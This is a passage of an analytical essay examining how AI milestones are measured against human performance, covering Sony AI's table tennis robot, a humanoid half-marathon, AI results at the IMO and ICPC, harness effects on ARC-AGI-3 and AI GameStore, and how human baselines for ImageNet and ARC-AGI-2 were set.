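Ace may also have benefited from being unfamiliar. Hirano said she normally works out what an opponent is expecting and notices when they are discouraged, but could do neither with a robot. She also found its shots hard to predict because it reached the right place early and stopped before hitting the ball. A best-of-three match leaves little time to get used to this. Shiomi did worse in her second session than her first, which gives no sign that she had found a weakness. However, she is only one player, and Sony AI was still improving the robot.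 The amateur who beat KataGo had first studied its losses, and nobody has reported a similar attempt on Ace.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement since April 2025 came from better learning, because Sony AI changed so much of the robot at once. It doubled the size of the policy network, made the critic eight times larger, trained the policy on shots from matches against professionals, and added a reward for moving into position early. It also removed more than 4 kilograms from the base, fitted stronger motors to two joints, and cut ball detection time from about 10 ms to 8.5 ms. Sony AI attributes most of the progress to retraining but says the new hardware allowed more spin. Testing the new policy on the old arm would help separate the effects of retraining and hardware, much as running old chess programs on new computers did.

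### Are the cameras fair?

John Billingsley, who helped start robot table tennis contests in 1983, objected that Ace's all-seeing cameras leave a two-eyed person little chance. He told O'Brien (2026), in *Meet ‘Ace,’ the paddle-wielding robot who just beat humans at ping pong*, that he did not want to belittle the achievement, but that Sony had used "sledgehammer techniques".

Michael Spranger, Sony AI's president, told O'Brien that it would be very easy to build a superhuman table tennis robot that sucks in the ball and shoots it back too fast for anyone to return. His team instead tried to keep Ace's speed and reach comparable to a skilled athlete's, so that it would have to win through decisions, tactics and, to some extent, skill.

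This is a good answer for the arm. In the April 2025 matches, people won points mostly with fast topspin shots that were stronger than their average, while SlashGear reports that Ace's winning shots differed little from its others. Stone says that this version hit the ball with less force and spin than people did. By 2026 Ace was hitting about as fast as the professionals but still could not match their highest spins. Kinjiro Nakamura, who played at the 1992 Olympics, said he had not thought one of Ace's shots was possible, but that a person might now be able to do it too.

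However, Billingsley objected to the cameras, which Spranger's answer does not address. Sony AI itself calls Ace's perception superhuman. Ace responds in less than a tenth of the time a person needs, and it measures spin that its opponents have to judge from the stroke and the ball's flight. RoboCup's Humanoid League would limit Ace to two of its twelve sensors.

The claim about tactics is also doubtful. Stone told Sony AI that most of the reinforcement learning went into skill, such as moving the joints and producing power or spin, and that tactics and strategy still had room for improvement. The 2026 policy can play nine kinds of shot, from three directions and three types of spin, and Ace samples from these during a match to be less predictable. So its wins are strong evidence of fast perception and precise control, but weaker evidence that it makes better decisions than its opponents.

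Sony AI could test whether Ace wins because of its fast reactions by training it with a human reaction time, as Oh and colleagues did with their fighting-game agents, so that it could learn to anticipate shots as people do. If Ace still beat professionals, its reaction time could not explain the wins. Restricting it to two cameras on the robot itself would separately test how much its view of the ball matters.

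Autonomous drones have beaten leading human pilots without using cameras around the course. In 2023, Swift, a drone from the University of Zurich, beat three champion pilots using an onboard camera and motion sensors. The pilots steered by video from their own drones, so both sides had a similar view, and their drones had similar motors. In 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat leading human pilots in Abu Dhabi, also using an onboard camera. Both drones won with a viewpoint limited like a human pilot's, whereas Ace's viewpoint is not limited to a human player's. But a racing drone follows a course it knows in advance, while Ace has to respond to an opponent who is trying to make it miss.

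### The Beijing half-marathon

On 19 April 2026, three days before Sony AI published its results, a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Honor ran a half-marathon in Beijing faster than the human world record. Surveys of AI researchers include a similar milestone, in which a two-legged robot outruns the best people over 5 kilometres.

A half-marathon is 21.1 kilometres and the human record is under an hour, so the robot must have averaged more than 21 kilometres an hour. Two years earlier, Rossi and colleagues had named Honda's ASIMO, with a top speed of 9 kilometres an hour, as the fastest motor-driven humanoid known to run. At that speed throughout, ASIMO would have needed about two hours and twenty minutes. The robot that won the Beijing race in 2025 took more than two and a half hours.

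To run this far, a robot's motors have to produce a lot of power without overheating, and its joints have to survive tens of thousands of steps. Rossi and colleagues thought in 2024 that motors were still far behind human muscle in energy, efficiency and the turning force they produce for their size. The Beijing result is strong evidence of progress on these problems. Control must have improved too, because a faster robot has less time to correct a stumble, but we can't tell from a finishing time how much of the gain came from the body and how much from control. The time also measures little of a robot's perception or decision-making, since a runner on a clear course does not have to predict what anyone else will do.

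The comparison with human runners also depends on the rules. In 2025, the robots ran in a separate lane, so they did not have to avoid the human runners. Teams could change batteries, and the winner needed three changes. A fresh battery weakens a claim about endurance but not one about running speed. Repairs during the race would weaken a claim about durability. If a person steered the robot by remote control, the result would still show what its motors and balance could do, but not that it could find its own way. O'Brien compares the 2026 robot with the human record without mentioning any of these conditions. On the finishing time alone, the robot's run is a milestone by any means.

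Ace has the opposite strengths. Its base slides along a track, so it never has to keep its balance. A humanoid has to balance while following the ball, which has so far proved much harder. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, twelve teams entered humanoids in a table tennis competition, where the robots played each other instead of people (Zhang, 2026, *Humanoid robots take on table tennis challenge at WHRG*). At the same games, a humanoid built by Galbot played tennis against Zheng Jie, a former champion. Global Times' *China's Galbot robot takes on tennis star Zheng Jie* (2026) reports that it traded forehands and backhands with her until she sent over a high, looping ball. The robot then had to move from side to side to keep up with the rally until it fell on its back, but it got up within seconds.

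## The International Mathematical Olympiad: the same contest under changing conditions

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for students under 20 who have not yet gone to university. Contestants sit two sessions of four and a half hours, with three problems in each. Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42. Contestants must write out a proof, as a correct answer alone isn't enough. They work alone with pen and paper.

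AI companies' best reported scores on the Olympiad problems rose from 28 in 2024 to 35 in 2025 and 42 in 2026. The conditions also changed each year, so better mathematics may explain only part of the rise.

| | Google DeepMind, 2024 | Google DeepMind, 2025 | OpenAI, 2025 | Huawei and Xiaohongshu, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 28 | 35 | 35 | 42 each |
| Score needed for gold | 29 | 35 | 35 | 29 |
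| People who won gold | 58 of 609 | 67 of 630 | 67 of 630 | 55 of 666 |
| Wording of the problems | People translated them into formal language | Official wording | Official wording | Not reported |
| Time | Up to three days for a problem | 4.5 hours a session | 4.5 hours a session | A fixed limit of unreported length |
| Graders | Two mathematicians with IMO experience | IMO coordinators | Three former medallists | IMO organisers |
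| Number of attempts and computing power | Not in the announcement | Parallel attempts, number not given | Not given | Not fully published |

The organisers set new medal cut-offs every year, so "gold" does not mean a fixed level of skill. In 2025, gold took five complete solutions. In 2026, a member of the British team won gold with four complete solutions and one point on another problem, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026).

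The 2025 problems were also unusual. Epoch AI, a research group, argues in *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the contest normally has two easy, two medium and two hard problems, but had only one hard problem in 2025. It bases this on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. The hard problem was among the three hardest since 2000, but an AI system could reach gold without solving it. Epoch AI saw the gold-level scores mainly as a gain in reliability.

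### 2024: four problems in up to three days

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes two systems that together solved four problems. AlphaProof combined a language model with AlphaZero's learning method. It searched for proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step, and learned from each proof that passed. It solved three problems, including one that only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem 19 seconds after receiving a translated version of it. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

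AlphaProof also kept learning during the contest. It made up variations of each contest problem and proved them until it could solve the original. Students don't get three days to practise on variations of an exam question. The 28 points are still a milestone, and a strict one in one respect, because Lean checked AlphaProof's proofs before the mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers graded them.

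### 2025: two gold-level scores

A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reported complete solutions to the first five problems, written in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit. Luong and Lockhart (2025) explained in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Google's model explored several possible solutions at once and combined them. The team had also given it a collection of good solutions to earlier problems and some general hints on IMO problems. Luong and Lockhart did not report how many solutions the model explored or how much computing power it used.

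OpenAI's Alexander Wei, quoted in the blog post *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), said that the company's model had no tools or internet access. Three former medallists graded each proof independently and then agreed on a score. OpenAI did not disclose its computing costs, which the post's author guessed were over $1 million.

OpenAI stressed that it had used general methods rather than building a system for the IMO. The methods may have been general, but Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* reports that three OpenAI researchers had set out a few months earlier to use the contest's problems to train a model to think for hours.

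Google's result had the IMO's support. The Express Tribune reported that the IMO was working officially with AI developers for the first time and that its judges had certified the results. *IMO 2025* (2025), a blog post about the event, objects that consulting a few graders is very different from the full grading process, and calls claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best". The dispute matters more for how the models produced their proofs than for the proofs themselves, which both companies published for anyone to check. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the organisation could not validate the methods, the computing power, or whether people had helped.

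Publicly available models did much worse on the same problems. *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on new competitions, found that they scored below 40%. Five leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, failed to produce a single complete solution in that test, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*. Yet *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* relays a claim that outside researchers got Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve five problems by adding many steps around it. The post's author had not checked how much those steps helped. If the claim holds, the added steps took the same model from no complete solutions to a gold-level score.

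### 2026: full marks

In July 2026, two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote), said their models had scored 42. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* reports that only seven of the 666 human contestants got that score. After the students had finished, the companies received the problems and had a set time to submit solutions.

Xiaohongshu said that IMO organisers graded its solutions and that the rules banned human intervention. *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) reports that the ban covered hints, edits to the answers and choosing between several solutions. These rules are stricter than any disclosed for the earlier results. But the ban doesn't stop a system from producing many solutions and choosing one itself, and neither company has fully published its number of attempts, model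 size or computing power.

Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reported that Xiaohongshu planned to release its model, dots-note-3.0, but had given no date. A release would let outsiders run the problems repeatedly and count how often a single attempt succeeds.

The investor Deedy Das also reported full marks for four other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) points out that agents based on Anthropic's Claude graded these solutions. That makes the scores much weaker evidence, especially for Anthropic's own model.

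An AI system that gets full marks only ties the best students. The maximum score is 42 points, so once a system reaches it, the IMO, like Pong, can no longer show how far ahead the system might be.

### Would a human team get the same medal?

Terence Tao, a mathematician who won IMO gold as a student, argued in July 2025 that an AI system's ability can vary by several orders of magnitude with the resources and help it receives. He asked readers to imagine changing the contest for a human team.

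The students might get several days for each problem, or have their team leader rewrite the problems in a more convenient form. They might use textbooks, computer algebra, proof-checking software or the internet. All six might work on one problem together and share their dead ends, while the leader suggested promising approaches. The leader might submit only the best of six solutions. If none was good enough, the team might withdraw without anyone learning that it had taken part. The students would still have written every solution, but Tao thought a team that couldn't always reach bronze under the normal rules might reliably win gold under some of these conditions.

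Several of his changes match what the companies disclosed. Google's 2024 systems had extra days, rewritten problems and proof-checking software. Its 2025 model had hints, example solutions and something like a team working in parallel. Silent withdrawal is harder to rule out. The 2026 rules dealt with hints and human selection, but companies still choose whether to announce a result, so the public can't tell whether others entered, did badly and said nothing.

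### The best of many attempts

A made-up example shows how much selection alone can add to a score. Suppose a student has a 90% chance of solving each of two easy problems, a 50% chance for each of two medium ones and a 10% chance for each of two hard ones, and scores either seven points or zero on each. The student's average total is 7 × (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 21 points, which would have earned a bronze medal in 2026.

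Now let several equally good students work separately, and let the leader submit a correct solution whenever one of them has found it:

chance of success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here p is one student's chance of solving the problem and n is the number of students.

| | One attempt | Best of 6 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each easy problem | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Each medium problem | 50% | 98% | over 99.9% |
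| Each hard problem | 10% | 47% | over 99.9% |
| Average total | 21 | 34 | 42 |

A bronze becomes a comfortable gold with six attempts and a perfect score with 100, though no student has become better at mathematics. If 100 attempts each fill the same 4.5-hour session, they also add up to 450 hours of work.

These figures are an upper limit because they assume that the attempts are independent and that the leader always recognises a correct proof. If every attempt misses the same idea, more attempts won't help. A leader who picked at random would do no better than a single student.

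Lean makes this choice easy, since it accepts only valid proofs. A system writing in ordinary language has to judge its own work, which is itself a useful mathematical skill. Wei said OpenAI's model "knew" it had no correct solution to the sixth problem, and it didn't offer one. This is a good sign, but the only evidence here is the company's own account of one problem.

*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* replies to Tao that almost all high-school students would still score zero with most of these advantages. The formula supports this, since someone with a one in 10,000 chance of solving a problem would have only about a 1% chance after 100 attempts. So the gold-level scores are good evidence that the systems could do mathematics far beyond most people. They are much weaker evidence that a system's single attempt was as good as a gold medallist's, and the companies would have to publish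 their single-attempt scores to settle that.

### A programming contest

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) raises the same problem, but its grading leaves less room for argument. Teams of three university students have five hours and one computer to write programs, which the judges run on hidden test cases. For the 2025 World Finals, OpenAI reported solving all 12 problems, compared with 11 for the best human team. Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, announced a gold-level result for a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.

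OpenAI's score was higher than any human team's, whereas full marks at the IMO equalled the best students' scores. But the students' single computer limits how many programs they can write and test at once, while a company can run many copies of a model in parallel. The score alone therefore does not show that OpenAI's models would have won with the students' equipment.

### From contest problems to research

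IMO contestants have an average of an hour and a half per problem. Daniel Litt, a mathematician quoted by Willison (2025), contrasts this with research, which takes months or years. A year of 40-hour weeks is about 1,400 times as long as an hour and a half. One of Litt's recent papers solved a problem he had been thinking about since 2017.

Research is also a different kind of work from the IMO. IMO problems need only school-level techniques, and the organisers know that each has a solution. Researchers have to choose a question, learn the relevant theory, and often work without knowing whether the statement they want to prove is true. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, recalled arriving at Cambridge with an IMO gold medal and being unable to help the researchers there. Emily Riehl, who wrote the Scientific American article about mathematicians' reactions, found in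 2025 that chatbots were usually right about standard topics but subtly wrong at the frontier of her field. Every model she asked made the same mistake about one concept in category theory, so more attempts would not have fixed it.

Tests on research problems have shown a similar gap. In July 2026, Asharq Al-Awsat cited a study in which every model tested scored below 10% on 25 unpublished research problems, a long way from full marks at the IMO. The figure applies only to those models, and scores on mathematics tests have risen too quickly for it to be a safe guide to later models.

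Open problems can test AI in a way that contests cannot, because no known solution could have appeared in a model's training data. A correct proof of an open conjecture is just as useful to mathematicians even if 10,000 failed attempts came before it. But to judge the AI's ability from the proof, they would still need to know how many other problems it had tried, who chose them and how much help it had.

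## Unfamiliar games: ARC-AGI-3 and AI GameStore

Models can't have seen the solution to a new, private game, just as they can't have seen the solution to an open problem in mathematics, and a game is much easier to score. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds AI tests, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 new puzzle games. Like the experiment with EMPA, it measures how many actions a player needs to work out and finish an unfamiliar game.

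### Games without instructions

The Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nobody tells the player what these actions do or how to win. In one game from ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), the player has to discover that the goal is to move around a map, transform a symbol until it matches, and bring it to another object.

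The designers left out words, numbers and recognisable pictures such as keys or flowers, so everyday knowledge helps less than in most video games. Quick reactions don't help, because nothing changes until the player acts. The first level of each game is easy and introduces the controls, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

Only 25 of the games are public. ARC Prize tests companies' models on 55 private games, and keeps another 55 for a competition.

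### How the score works

A model gets a score for each level it finishes:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 115%

If the human baseline is 10 actions, a model that also takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Squaring the ratio of human to model actions makes it hard to earn a good score by trying everything. The cap on each level's score stops one lucky shortcut from making up for several bad levels. The formula printed in the paper applies the cap slightly differently, but the paper's text and ARC Prize's scoring documentation both give 115% as the limit.

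Later levels count for more, since the weight of each level is its number. Here is a made-up game with five levels:

| Level | Human baseline | AI's actions | Level score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 115% | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 2 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 3 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 25% | 4 |
| 5 | 50 | Not finished | 0% | 5 |

The model finished four of the five levels, but its weighted average is 33%. Perfect play on those four would have scored 67%, because the last level carries a third of the weight. The total score is the average of the scores for all the games.

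To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. A finished level therefore scores at least about 4%, so a very low total means the model finished almost no levels, not that it finished them slowly.

ARC-AGI-3 counts only moves in the game as actions. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that a model's internal computation is not counted. A model can therefore consider many alternatives before each move. Like Atari 100k, ARC-AGI-3 sets a human limit on the number of actions, but it does not limit computing power or thinking time.

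### The people behind the baseline

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports a study of 458 members of the public (the paper counts 486) at a testing centre in San Francisco. Each person tried about nine games in a 90-minute session, with one attempt at each. Staff asked them to wrap up a game after 20 minutes. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them finished every level.

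ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least some of the people who tried each game finished it. On the 25 public games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts (42%). All ten people who tried one game finished it, while only two of 14 finished another. The private games are harder, so one person playing all 55 would probably score well below 100%. The 100% figure also reflects how ARC Prize chose the games. It tested 414 candidates and dropped or revised those that too few people could finish.

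The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who finished that level. It leaves out people who got stuck, so it is a higher standard than the median of everyone who tried. It can also depend on very few people. Only two of the 12 people who tried the game sp80 reached the end, so the baseline for its last level comes from those two.

The standard was even higher at launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that the baseline was the second-best of ten players, with scores capped at 100% per level. ARC Prize changed both within weeks, after finding a level where an early choice, made before the player could know better, ruled out the shortest route. A player who guessed right could set a baseline that good reasoning alone would not reach.

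If ten people finish a level in 10, 12, 14, 16, 18, 20, 22, 26, 30 and 40 actions, the second-best result is 12 and the median is 20. ARC Prize uses the slower of the two middle results as the median when the number of players is even.

| AI's actions | Score under the old rule | Score under the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 115% |
| 20 | 36% | 100% |
| 40 | 9% | 25% |

A model that plays like the median person goes from 36% to 100% on this level. Yet ARC Prize estimated that the two changes together added only half a percentage point to scores. The baseline hardly mattered for AI models because they were finishing so few levels, but it matters a great deal for a model that finishes nearly all of them.

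### From under 1% to 99.9%

At launch, no leading model reached 1% on ARC-AGI-3. The highest score was 0.37% under the original rules, by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and 0.50% under the revised rules, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. If every game had six levels, a model could score about 0.5% by matching the human baseline on the first level of six games and completing no other levels.

Four months later, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that shows a model the game, passes on its actions and determines what it can remember or use.

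The two harnesses differ in what Astra could remember from one move to the next. With the Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes down and loses the rest of its reasoning after each move, including any it later needs. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, it kept the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories so that the model could keep using them.

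ARC Prize ran Astra with both harnesses at several settings for how much it should reason:

| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored above 96% even at the lowest setting, so it could already work out nearly all of these games. Its lower scores with the Standard harness were mostly due to forgetting, and they understated its competence.

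GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model than Astra, showed the same effect. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the same two changes for that model. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of a game called cd82. With its reasoning kept and its history condensed, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels. Eight of the 11 people who tried the game had finished it.

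### Which harness is the fair one?

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the objection that Astra's top score relied on proprietary software that rival developers cannot use. This is a good reason to use the Standard harness for comparing companies' models, as ARC Prize does. The objection is less persuasive for comparing a model with people, because a person remembers why they made their last move without writing it down, and the Provider Adapter gives a model something similar. But the people in the study did not have a notepad, so neither harness matches their conditions exactly.

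A harness can also contain all or much of the solution. ARC Prize released one that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists another, built with as much human help as possible, at 95.3% on those games. Such scores measure the people who wrote the harness at least as much as the model. This objection does not apply to the features that helped Astra, because they contain no strategy for these games.

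A harness that researchers at Duke University built for ARC Prize is harder to classify. They designed it using three public games, and ARC Prize then tested it on the full public set. On a version of one game, it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, while on another the model scored 0% with or without it. According to the paper, neither game was among the original three, so the harness worked on one new game and failed on another. *ARC-AGI-3* takes these results as evidence that such harnesses do not carry over to unseen games, but they are more mixed than that conclusion suggests.

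ARC Prize originally planned to keep harness results off its official leaderboard. Since Astra, it has reported labeled scores from both the Standard and Provider Adapter harnesses.

### Fewer moves than the median person

With the Provider Adapter at maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. With a reduction of that size, Astra would need fewer than ten actions on a level that takes the median person 20. That would also beat the second-best player on the made-up level above, but how often Astra would do so in the real games depends on how widely people's results vary.

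ARC Prize had expected the opposite: that even an AI that could solve the games would need more exploration than a person. In August 2025, a month after releasing a preview of the test, it reported a clear divide between people and AI in how efficiently they used actions. The best program in its preview competition needed about 256,000 actions to complete 18 levels. It had learned which moves changed the screen, but otherwise searched more or less at random.

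This turned out to be true only of programs that search by brute force. ARC Prize found that leading models' results were closer to all or nothing. Once a model understands how a game works, it generally finishes in about as many actions as a person. Astra took notes in a compact shorthand of its own, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisation's report on the previous year, equates efficient use of actions with learning efficiency. This is partly right for Astra, which needed very little experience of each new game, unlike AlphaGo or Agent57. But people had less reason to save moves than the score implies. ARC Prize paid them $5 for each game they solved, regardless of how many actions they took, and their time was limited. Pressing a key to see what happens is often quicker for a person than working it out.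 Astra could reason at length before every move without losing points, so its lower action count may partly reflect more thinking per move.

The games were new to Astra, but it may have been trained on similar ones. ARC Prize had published 25 games of this kind, and the paper warns that a company could generate large numbers of similar games and train a model on them. It suggests that something like this happened with ARC Prize's earlier puzzles, because Google's Gemini 3 referred to their colours correctly when it was given only numbers and had not been told which colour each number stood for. The announcement of Astra's scores does not address whether OpenAI trained it on similar games. The people in the study had presumably played other video games, but not thousands of imitations of this test.

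### What each game cost

The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize compares this with the $12.78 it paid people per game attempted, before bonuses. People finished 42% of their attempts on the public games, so each game they finished cost about $35 with the bonus. By that measure, Astra cost roughly ten times as much as people. The ratio is probably somewhat lower on the private games, where people finish less often.

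ARC Prize also makes a much more lopsided comparison, using the cost of the energy a brain consumes. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so 90 minutes of thinking uses 0.03 kilowatt-hours. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, a session costs 0.6 cents, or less than a tenth of a cent per game. But the price of running Astra covers more than electricity, just as a participant's fee covers more than food. A fair energy comparison would require knowing how much electricity Astra used, which can't be determined from its price.

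### Why ARC Prize does not call it AGI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do or learn roughly anything a person can. At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day look back on the model as the arrival of AGI.

ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". It had said at launch, when every model was scoring below 1%, that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard in response to the result. Its caution is reasonable because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and a person can usually finish one in minutes. Real tasks often have neither fixed rules nor definite goals, and many take far longer.

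### AI GameStore: two minutes of ordinary games

ARC Prize designed its games as a test. In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) started from games people already play for fun. They chose 100 popular titles from Apple's App Store and the games shop Steam, had a language model write a simplified version of each, and corrected the results by hand. They recruited 106 people online, and each person played ten of the games for two minutes per game.

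Seven leading models released in 2025 played the same games. Unlike in ARC-AGI-3, they received a description of each game and the available keys. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, scored about 8% of the human median. To calculate this, Ying and colleagues set the median person's score in each game to 100, raised any result below 1 to 1, and took the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them.

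This average combines two kinds of results. On 30% to 40% of the games, the models scored under 1% of the human median. On most of the others they made some progress, typically reaching 10% to 30%. A model that scored 30 on sixty games and 1 on the other forty would have a geometric mean of 30^0.6 = 7.7, close to the actual results, and an ordinary mean of 18.4. The geometric mean also depends on the minimum score of 1. If Ying and colleagues had set the minimum at 0.1 and the model had scored that low on the forty games it failed, its geometric mean would fall to about 3.

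Some of the failures were basic. In a puzzle about sorting coloured liquids, GPT-5.2 kept trying to pour one colour onto another, which the rules forbid. People made the same mistake at first but soon stopped. In a game based on Angry Birds, GPT-5.2 often fired away from the target.

The models were too slow to play in real time, so the harness paused the game every second. During each pause, the model chose its key presses for the next second, in five steps of a fifth of a second each. Models took 12 to 18 times as long as people to finish the two minutes of play, or 12 to 18 seconds per decision. Without the pauses, a model would have made only seven to ten decisions in a game.

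The pauses therefore help the models a great deal, but the harness also restricts them. A person can react to something halfway through a second, while a model has already chosen its next few key presses. This could matter in the 45 games that depend on fast reactions, but it can't explain the whole gap, because the models did about as badly on games that need little timing, such as puzzles.

Memory may be a larger handicap. The models could keep a notepad between turns, along with recent screenshots and actions, but not all of their earlier reasoning. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that such an arrangement can hide much of a model's ability. In one test of a different harness, Ying and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code on the ten public games. It scored 12.5% of the human median, compared with 5.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in the usual harness. The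 improvement could be due to the newer model rather than the harness, or to chance, since with only ten games the uncertainty range for the older model ran from 2% to 17%.

Nobody appears to have published AI GameStore scores for Astra or other recent models. The reported gap may be badly out of date, since even somewhat newer models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch, and Astra nearly reached the maximum six months later. Epoch AI saw a similar change when it had models play an unfamiliar board game repeatedly. At first it saw little sign that they improved with experience, but since Astra's release it reports that leading models score above the median person on average and occasionally match the best.

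## Which people set the human standard

Several of these milestones depended on whose score counted as human. The tester who set DeepMind's human standard for Atari games often scored far below the record holders. Soon after releasing ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize changed its human standard from the second-best player to the median player. The human score on ImageNet, the photograph-labelling test, came from one person, and a second person did much worse.

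### ImageNet: two annotators

Programs competed on ImageNet every year from 2010 to 2017. For each photograph, a program named five of 1,000 possible categories, and it made an error if the official label was not among them. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the error rate of "a trained human" as about 5%.

The human error rate on ImageNet comes from Russakovsky and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. They built a web page on which a person could search the 1,000 categories, look at 13 example photographs of each, and choose five categories. Their first annotator practised on 500 photographs, then labelled 1,500 more and got 5.1% wrong. At the average pace of one photograph a minute, labelling those 1,500 takes 25 hours. The second annotator practised on 100 photographs, then labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong.

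On the 204 photographs that both annotators labelled, the first made 11 errors and the second made 24, so harder photographs alone don't explain the difference between them. About half of the second annotator's errors came from overlooking the right category, which more practice would probably have helped with. Only five photographs were mislabelled by both, so the error rate would have been 2.4% if a photograph counted as correct whenever either annotator was right.

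| Human standard | Error rate | Photographs | When a program did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second annotator | 12.0% | 258 | 2013 (11.7%) |
| First annotator | 5.1% | 1,500 | February 2015 |
| Either annotator right | 2.4% | 204 | By 2017 (2.25%) |

The pair's figure is generous because two people can name up to ten categories between them. It is also imprecise because it rests on only five errors. The second annotator labeled only 258 photographs, so that person's error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 16%, a range wide enough to move the 2013 date by a year in either direction.

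*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported the first published error rate below 5.1%, but cautioned that this did not mean machines were better at recognising objects in general. People and programs made different kinds of mistakes. Fine distinctions, such as those between breeds of dog, accounted for 37% of the first annotator's errors but only 7% of those made by GoogLeNet, the winning program of 2014. GoogLeNet often missed small or thin objects, which the annotator never did. A dog breeder might therefore have set a harder standard, and someone with no practice would have set a much easier one. This makes it a mistake to treat 5.1% as average human performance, as *AI Performance on Human Tasks* does.

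People also chose the labels that count as correct. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled ImageNet's validation photographs, which are separate from those used to score the two annotators. They judged about 12% of the original labels wrong and found that a third of the photographs had more than one valid label. Allowing five answers per photograph reduces the problem of multiple valid labels, but some answers marked wrong may still have been correct.

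The problem is worse when the questions are matters of opinion. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (2025), Ying, Collins and colleagues gave 117 people questions from nine tests of social and everyday reasoning. People agreed with the official answers 69.7% of the time. On a test of whether remarks were supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, less often than random guessing would. A model with a perfect score on that test would be "above human level" mainly at agreeing with whoever wrote the official answers.

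### ARC-AGI-2: 100% or little more than half

ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize introduced in March 2025, consists of coloured-grid puzzles like those in ConceptARC. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report testing candidate puzzles on 407 people, who succeeded in 8,277 of 13,405 attempts (62%).

As it later did with ARC-AGI-3's games, ARC Prize kept a puzzle only if at least two people had solved it, though here solving part of it within the first two tries was enough. The human panel's 100% on the leaderboard means only that every puzzle passed this filter. A puzzle can pass even if most people fail it. If nine people try a puzzle and each has a chance p of solving it, then:

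chance of at least two solvers = 1 − (1 − p)⁹ − 9p(1 − p)⁸

A puzzle that half of people can solve passes 98% of the time. One that only a fifth can solve still passes 56% of the time, and one that a ninth can solve passes 26%.

The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* compares the panel's 100% with the other figures in circulation.

| "Human score" | What it measures |
|---|---|
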